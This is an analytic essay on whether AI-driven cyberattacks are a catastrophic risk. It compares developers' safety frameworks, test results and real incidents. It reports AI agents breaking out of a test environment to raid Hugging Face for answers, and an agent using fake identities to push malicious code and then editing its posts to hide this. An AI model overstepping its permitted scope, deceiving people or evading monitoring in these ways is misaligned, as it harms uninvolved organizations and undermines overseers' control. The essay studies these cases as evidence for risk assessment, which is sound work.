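# Is AI-enabled cyber offense a catastrophic risk?

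## What counts as a catastrophe, and who puts AI cyberattacks in that class?

Cyber offense means breaking into, disrupting or damaging other people's computer systems. An attack usually starts with a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Software makers fix vulnerabilities with patches, updates that protect a machine only once they are installed on it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Most attacks end in stolen data, stolen money or computers that stop working. The physical danger comes mainly from attacks on operational technology (OT), the computers that run power plants, waterworks and factories.

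Until recently, only a small number of human experts could find zero-days in well-defended software and write working exploits for them. AI systems can now do both without a person guiding each step. People in the field mostly agree that this will do harm, but they disagree over whether it is a catastrophic risk, like biological weapons, that justifies withholding a model or stopping its training, or a serious harm that societies can absorb and repair.

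The disagreement affects AI developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two thresholds for cyber offense, and in September 2026 it announced that a model had crossed the higher one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no cyber threshold in its main policy, although it has kept models from the general public because of their hacking ability. Much of the difference stems from what each company means by "catastrophic".

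### How much damage makes a catastrophe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm", while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) addresses "catastrophic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

| Text | Deaths and injuries | Money | Place of cyber offense |
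|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | A tracked category with two thresholds |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No figure; harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No figure | No threshold |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident | Or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident | Covered where a model attacks without meaningful human oversight |

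If an AI system acting alone did $5 billion of property damage and killed nobody, the damage would be five times California's threshold for a catastrophe but at most a few percent of OpenAI's. Nobody would call it a destabilization of global systems. Although California's monetary threshold is low, the statute's cyberattack clause excludes attacks supervised by a human, so it would not cover a gang that directed a model step by step through the same attack.

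OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code for AI developers, uses the legal threshold for catastrophic risk, which it gives as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI adds that its Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses the term in its plain meaning rather than as statutes define it, and it deals with such laws in separate compliance documents. Its compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyber offense. A company can therefore treat AI cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk under California law and leave them off its own list without contradicting itself.

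### OpenAI: a tracked danger since 2023

OpenAI has tracked cyber offense since its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 18, 2023, which listed it with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy. In April 2025, the company dropped persuasion as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier for further research, but kept cyber and biology as tracked categories.

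A risk must meet five criteria to earn that place under the 2025 version. It must be plausible, with an identifiable causal path to severe harm; measurable, with tests that closely track the danger; and severe, with a threat scenario that reaches the severe-harm figures. It must also be net new, meaning the outcome was impossible with the tools of about 2021 at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost. Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

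Cyber offense fits the last two criteria least clearly. State hackers broke into well-defended systems long before 2021, so the threat is net new only if AI makes attacks cheaper, adds attackers or increases the scale. The fifth criterion requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Engineers can restore a hacked power grid, so the damage is at least partly remediable, but people feel a blackout at once, which is enough for OpenAI. Cyber therefore stays on OpenAI's list despite the most common argument for treating it as a lesser risk, that victims recover.

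A model reaches the lower of the two thresholds, High, if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI then requires security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse. It also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior if the model will be used widely inside the company.

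A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or if, told only the broad goal, it can plan new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI doesn't mention damage in either condition. Its short rationale is that a model that could find and use exploits in all software might let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company wrote in 2023 that this "would" lead to catastrophe, but changed the word to "could" in 2025. It also narrowed the first condition from zero-days "across all software projects" to zero-days in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI gives a scale of harm for the matching threshold in biology, millions of deaths,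 but not for cyber. It publicly asserts that breaking into hardened systems could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but does not work out how.

### From High to Critical in seven months

If a model reached Critical, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them, so it would have to write the rules for its most dangerous models when one appeared.

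In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. The finding was precautionary. OpenAI had no proof that Astra met either condition for Critical, but the results were strong enough that it could no longer show that Astra met neither. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent.

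By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were nearing or reaching the top of the framework's scale.

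On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model at that level. The company's experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and build working exploits from them. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and cleared the model for release. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added monitors that can stop the model mid-task, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, with a wider program for defenders to follow.

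Twenty-five days passed between "cannot rule out" and "Critical, and cleared for release". The designation describes what the model can do with the safeguards off, and is not a forecast of catastrophe. The assurance that nothing terrible will follow depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI itself judges. To its credit, OpenAI delayed training and release because of the designation. But the case shows that a developer can put cyber offense in its most serious class and still sell the model within weeks.

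OpenAI's later texts focus less on kinds of danger and more on stages in a model's development and use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify its practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) covers, in order, containment during research, monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. That order makes sense after the Hugging Face break-in, because the model involved was not yet a product and a framework built mainly around release decisions would have applied too late.

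### Anthropic: no threshold, but a locked door

Anthropic treated cyber offense as a possible catastrophe in 2023 but has never given it its own threshold for stronger safeguards. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, outlined a future danger level at which AI would be the main source of national security risk in some major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating and set no threshold for them.

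Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has four rows: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The table includes hacking only as a means to something else. For example, the third row covers the risk that a model working inside an AI company or a government might sabotage it, such as by planting vulnerabilities in code.

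Anthropic has been more cautious than its four thresholds require. In 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and then to its successor, Mythos 5, because of the models' cyber ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts that the company kept Mythos 5 for invited organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. The public got Fable 5, the same model with broader blocking of dangerous requests. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remains free to take measures such as pausing development even where its policy does not require them, and the Mythos decisions appear to rest on that discretion. The company could therefore lift the restrictions without breaking any published threshold.

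Why leave cyber out? In an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company gives four criteria for choosing which threats to prioritize:

- high potential damage combined with high likelihood
- a clear role for AI in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create
- scenarios that survive a comparison with history, with lower priority for attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern
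- some additional factors, among them how hard it is to get early warning of a threat and respond in time

Anthropic does not apply these criteria to cyber offense in the appendix. Just before the criteria, it lists research on many risks, including its Threat Intelligence team's monitoring of cyberattacks. What follows is therefore inference.

The first criterion, read together with Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, could explain the omission of cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are very likely, but one that threatens humanity's existence or the stability of global systems is much less likely. However, a footnote to the same criterion suggests including them. It describes expected damage as the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all potential harms. By that measure, thousands of moderate attacks could outweigh one unlikely disaster.

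History better explains the omission. Cyberattacks are common but have not killed on the scale of a pandemic, so they look like the "less damaging" attacks to which Anthropic gives lower priority. The early-warning factor also fits, because small cyberattacks come before large ones and defenders can learn from them, whereas the first sign of an engineered pathogen may be an outbreak. But the history criterion includes an exception for cases where AI changes the pattern, and Anthropic restricted Mythos as if it might be such a case. The second criterion hardly supports the omission any longer either, because there would have been little point in restricting Mythos if human hackers could already do everything it does.

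The company's general defense is that concentrating on a few risks produces sturdier safeguards, some of which carry over to other dangers, and that analyzing many more would spread its attention too thin. This argument has some merit, since automated filters that block dangerous requests were a central part of its protection against biological weapons, and Fable 5 relies on filters as well.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed Anthropic's second report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and called it "odd, even now, to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models". He said he understood the argument that cyber is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought that Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice. He also worries that a developer who picks out three threat models will focus on those and neglect everything else. But he expects the leading developers to act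 on an obvious danger whether or not a model technically crosses a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release seem good so far.

The August report is some evidence for his complaint. It has no cyber chapter or cyber rating, yet ai.rud.is found that cyber drove more of the change in the document than anything else. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" mainly because Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during an outside test. The company also counts cyber offense, with coding and biology, among the high-risk abilities it tries to stop competitors from copying from its models. Because the report covers cyber only under other headings, Anthropic never has to publish a single judgment of how large the cyber risk is.

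### Other developers and governments

Few of the other large developers and governments that have written on the subject leave cyber out. Google DeepMind has had cyber thresholds since the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Under the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Added harm is closer to what people care about than OpenAI's list of capabilities, but it is also harder to measure.

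Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from outcomes and names three in cyber that Meta would treat as catastrophic: an automated, start-to-finish takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them; and widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale. OpenAI says this document informed its own five criteria. The first outcome is a surprising entry, because a break-in at a single company could ruin it and still fall short of California's threshold of a billion dollars, let alone OpenAI's of hundreds of billions. Meta seems to have chosen it as a sign of what else such a model could do, which makes it more of a capability threshold than a catastrophe.

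*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, describes the companies' own policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists cyber offense as one of four systemic risks. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. "Systemic" is broader than "catastrophic", and the Code attaches no number of deaths to it. Developers that sign the Code have to assess cyber offense even if they don't believe that hacking could bring down a society.

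OpenAI meets that duty with three tiers of cyber ability. The top tier repeats the two conditions for Critical almost word for word, so a model with Astra's designation would belong there too. The same description of abilities therefore applies under a legal standard of $1 billion in damage and a company standard of hundreds of billions, so the tiers cannot be measuring the size of the damage.

China's official position is closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the country's national committee for cybersecurity standards in September 2024, lists automated cyberattacks among the ordinary risks of AI in cyberspace. Under the misuse of dual-use technology, it also puts AI-designed cyberweapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically in the same entry as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, without setting a threshold of harm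 for either.

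## What have AI systems done in tests and in real attacks?

OpenAI and the EU's code both judge a model's cyber danger by what it can do, so both sides of the dispute need to know what models have done so far. Tests measure ability, usually with the safeguards off and nobody defending the target. In a few of those tests, models attacked real organizations that nobody had told them to attack. Those incidents show whether the abilities work outside the laboratory and how well the testers control the models. Companies and governments also report on how criminals and spies use AI, but they can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed and traced to AI.

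### Tests of hacking ability

The argument over hacking tests goes back to April 2024, when Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They set up OpenAI's GPT-4 as an agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, and tested it on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 when it was given the public description of each flaw, but only one without the descriptions. None of the other models they tested exploited any.

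Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, argued in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the agent may have copied its exploits, because it could search the web and working exploits for many of these flaws were easy to find there. The original paper reported that GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it probably didn't remember those exploits from training, but it could still have found them online. The drop from 13 to one was probably the more important result. An agent in 2024 could sometimes exploit a flaw that a person had found and described, but could hardly ever find and exploit one by itself.

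By 2026 the best models could do both. In OpenAI's tests, its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then tested it on 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and wrote much less text to do it. It also found and used two zero-days, although the test only called for exploiting known flaws.

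OpenAI designated Astra as Critical partly because of expert tests in which the model combined several browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file. The model also gained full control of an operating system, starting with only an ordinary user's rights.

An outside test had more mixed results. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to give the model 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its browser exploit worked only with a protective layer switched off, whereas OpenAI's experts saw Astra break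 through that kind of layer. Both findings can be right, since the targets and setups differed. But the Critical designation depends on the claim that Astra can defeat hardened systems, and the evidence for that claim comes mainly from OpenAI's own assessment.

### Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models practice attacks. It can be used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, no model had completed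 Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system.

Eight months after Mythos Preview's success, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI deliberately left no route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without any guidance on how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the remaining run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

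The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which the range differed from a well-defended network:

- Automated protection ran on the machines, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.
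- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they worked poorly inside the simulation.
- The machines had only the patches available before September 2026.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

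Most of these differences made the attack easier. The lack of users and old systems may have made it harder, because real attackers often get in by deceiving an employee or finding a forgotten server. The missing security team seems the most important difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, which might give defenders time to notice an intruder and cut off access, but Zero Energy did not test whether they would. AISI also notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

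Results with the safeguards off are relevant to what an ordinary criminal can do, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. It also gives AISI's figures for the cost of a long test run, which was about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the same delay held for Zero Energy, a model able to solve it could be available to criminals in 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

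### Attacks that nobody asked for

The break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark by academic researchers that measures whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working exploit (Willison, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

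According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May 2026, when agents in training runs started using that package server to leave each other notes. One wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In late June, agents on ExploitGym took control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server failed a week later. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

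The next day, agents began to exploit another unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test and set out to get them. They started with login credentials that users had left exposed online and used further flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. In a forensic analysis summarized by The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

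Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits much of the detection to the company's own AI tools and reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI did not realize that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the break-in ended. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

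This incident is better evidence of real-world ability than any cyber range, because Hugging Face is a working company with live systems and people defending them. OpenAI (2026) concluded that abilities once seen as theoretical apply in real-world settings. The incident is weaker evidence of how much damage AI can do, because Hugging Face's defenses caught the agents, though late, and the agents were looking for test answers. An attacker who wanted to sabotage the company would have used the same access differently.

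A second incident followed at AISI within two weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it judged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier prevented it.

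Ten runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often AI agents misbehave. Nine of the ten were by Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about one in five of its 43 runs. Those nine were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot say when, or whether, the agents understood that their targets were real.

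The agents in both incidents were trying to finish their assigned task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", meaning that the system does what it was asked to do by means the person would never have accepted. A hard task, strong hacking skills and weak containment are enough to make such a system dangerous, even if it has no hostile goals.

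Developers may be able to train some of this behavior out of their models. OpenAI built test scenarios modeled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests. Astra never did. But a developer's own tests can't cover every situation, and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra also exceeded its permitted scope in independent tests.

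### What criminals and spies have done

In 2025, Anthropic published two of the best-known accounts of real attacks. In August, it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. The criminal also used it to help decide which data to take and how much money to demand.

The second account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, followed in November. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. They had told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at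 only four to six critical decision points per campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security professionals were unconvinced. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that defenders use to check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized this omission and thought existing defenses would probably catch the open-source tools involved. The 80 to 90 percent figure can also be misleading, because a model can carry out thousands of routine steps while people make the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and when to move from scouting to breaking in.

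Anthropic said that it had notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities, who may therefore have seen the evidence, but outsiders still can't check it. The company also corrected its announcement within a day, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The critics were right about the evidence, but their doubt that a model could do this much of an attack now looks mistaken, since OpenAI's agents did more at Hugging Face eight months later with no human operator.

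In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported a more modest use of AI, in malicious programs that query a language model while they run. Russian state hackers had used one of these programs against Ukraine, but others still looked experimental.

Two findings from late 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the first nine months of the year, the security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked 7,500 extortion attacks, in which hackers steal data for sale or ransom. It found none that AI had automated, though some of the attackers may have used AI tools (Wilson, 2026, *The AI cyber threat is already here*, Financial Times). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), however, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

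The two findings differ partly because Orange's count stops at about the time the NCSC's rise begins. In addition, Orange looks for extortion attacks that AI ran, whereas the NCSC includes any attack that AI assisted. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the NCSC's cases caused downtime and others only gave the attackers a foothold for later use. A foothold may show up in an extortion count only months later, or never. The coverage of the NCSC's warning also gives no number of attacks, so the marked rise could have started from a very low base.

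The organizations also see different evidence. Anthropic can read what an attacker typed into Claude, but it can't see attacks run on other companies' models. An investigator on the victim's side sees the break-in and has to infer what role AI played. Orange's "none" therefore means none that it could identify, although the NCSC finds that current AI tools are noisy and easy to detect.

Orange's figures also provide a rough check on whether AI has already changed the overall trend. Extortion attacks rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, or roughly 36% a year. If the pace of the first nine months of 2026 continues, the year's total will be 10,000, about 41% more than in 2025. That is slightly faster growth than before, but much less than one would expect if AI had already transformed this kind of crime.

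According to the NCSC, attackers are combining software made for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools search for weaknesses quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run, but so far they have exploited only familiar kinds, and ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

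Most criminals do not need anything like Astra's abilities. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, told the Financial Times that hackers mostly use AI for phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords. He said few will spend time and money on zero-days "if they can just get in for free with phishing". He makes an exception for the leading state hackers, who he suspects are stockpiling their most advanced exploits for later, so "we don't really see what they have, only what they use". If he is right, reported attacks are weak evidence of what the most capable attackers can do.

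## Would the damage stay bounded, or could it reach catastrophic scale?

The best evidence on how much damage a cyberattack can do comes from incidents that involved little or no AI.

### What past cyber disasters cost

The usual benchmark is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular with Ukrainian businesses. It then spread by itself and made the data on each machine unreadable. Within hours it had reached companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House estimate, reported by Andy Greenberg in Wired in 2018, put the damage at about $10 billion. There were no confirmed deaths. Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in roughly ten days.

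In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike did damage on a similar scale by accident, when a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had direct losses of $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and it took about a week to get 97% of the affected computers running again. Both incidents were systemic cyber events, in which one attack or failure hits many organizations at once through something they share.

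Attacks on physical equipment have done less damage. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Britain and EU states blame Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's grid in December 2025. The attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

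In July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems through controllers connected to the internet. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted* describes boil-water notices and a switch to manual operation. Reports point to an Iranian group, but the article calls the attribution uncertain. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has 152,000 public water systems, so the campaign targeted fewer than one in a thousand.

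In October, hackers spoiled food across France by remotely switching on the defrost function in supermarket freezers (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). The finance minister told parliament that the attacks had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets (AsiaOne, 2026, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*). Even if each store had lost $100,000 of food, the total would be $70 million.

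None of these incidents comes near OpenAI's "severe harm". NotPetya did at most about 5% of the economic damage that the definition requires. California's threshold is much lower, at $1 billion. NotPetya and CrowdStrike both passed it if lost business counts as lost property. The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance this year, which Wilson calls the largest robbery in history, passed it either way. By that standard, cyberattacks were already catastrophic before AI had much to do with them.

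Deaths are harder to count, because they tend to be among hospital patients who were already ill. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier had delayed a patient's blood test, and that the delay had contributed to the patient's death. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed 42 to 67 older patients on Medicare, the public insurance program, between 2016 and 2021. That is about California's figure of 50 deaths, but the law counts deaths from a single incident, and these came from many attacks over six years.

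### Why many scholars expect bounded harm

Political scientists were debating cyber catastrophe long before AI could hack. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid used Clausewitz's definition of war, which requires an act to be potentially lethal, to be a means of making an opponent comply, and to serve a political goal. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He classed the known political attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are older than computers and usually less violent than war. Code has no explosive force of its own, so it can hurt people only through a machine that is already dangerous.

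In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argues that being able to do harm doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. A state that shuts down an enemy's grid gains little unless it can exploit the outage, usually with soldiers, before power returns. It also can't easily threaten such an attack, because describing it would reveal what the victim needs to fix. Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks mostly help states that are already strong.

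Both arguments fit the record well, but they concern war between states. Gartzke's argument doesn't apply to a group that wants destruction for its own sake, or to an AI agent that damages a network while trying to score well on a test.

Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", from a 2021 article in *International Security*, is more useful here because it concerns the mechanics of hacking. Attackers have to turn someone else's system against its owner without being noticed. They want to work fast, to cause intense effects and to keep control of what happens, but each of these comes at the expense of the others:

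- Speed leaves less time to study the target, so the effects are likely to be weaker and mistakes more common.
- Intensity requires access to more systems, or more sensitive ones. That takes time and raises the chance of discovery or of an effect nobody planned.
- Control requires patient study and testing, which slows the operation and usually limits how much it can attempt.

The attacks on Ukraine fit this pattern. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout spent months inside the power companies' networks to cause an outage of a few hours. The more ambitious 2016 attack was also meant to disable equipment that protects power lines from damage, but that part failed because of a programming error. The hackers behind NotPetya gave up control for speed and intensity, and the malware spread back into Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft.

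AI has clearly raised the limit on speed, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Its effect on intensity is mixed. AI lets one attacker work on many targets at once, but there is little evidence yet that it can produce deeper physical effects in a plant it has never seen. Control may even get worse, since the agents at Hugging Face and in AISI's tests did things nobody had asked for. AI could also improve control by letting attackers rehearse operations more thoroughly, but this has mostly not been seen yet.

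The trilemma explains why cyberattacks achieve less than strategists hope. It is a much weaker reason to expect the damage to stay bounded, because most of it doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't care about control. The attackers behind the costliest cyberattack on record lost control of it.

The other main argument for bounded harm is that people can restore computers after an attack. They can recover a deleted database from a backup, and when a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to substations and closed the switches by hand. Nobody can recall a released pathogen or bring back the people it kills. This is probably the best reason to rank cyber risk below biological risk, but the argument has two gaps.

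Some damage is physical. In the Aurora test of 2007, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Large power transformers can take years to replace, and people can die while they wait for repairs. Texas counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power, many of them for days. Bad weather caused that blackout, but a cyberattack that caused an equally long one in the same cold could kill a similar number of people. Such a toll would be about five times California's figure for deaths but well short of OpenAI's "thousands".

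### How an attack could become a catastrophe

Cyberattacks would have to do many times more damage than they have so far to cost hundreds of billions of dollars or kill thousands of people. Possible multipliers are shared software, easier access to expertise in operational technology, many attacks at once, and AI agents that spread without human direction.

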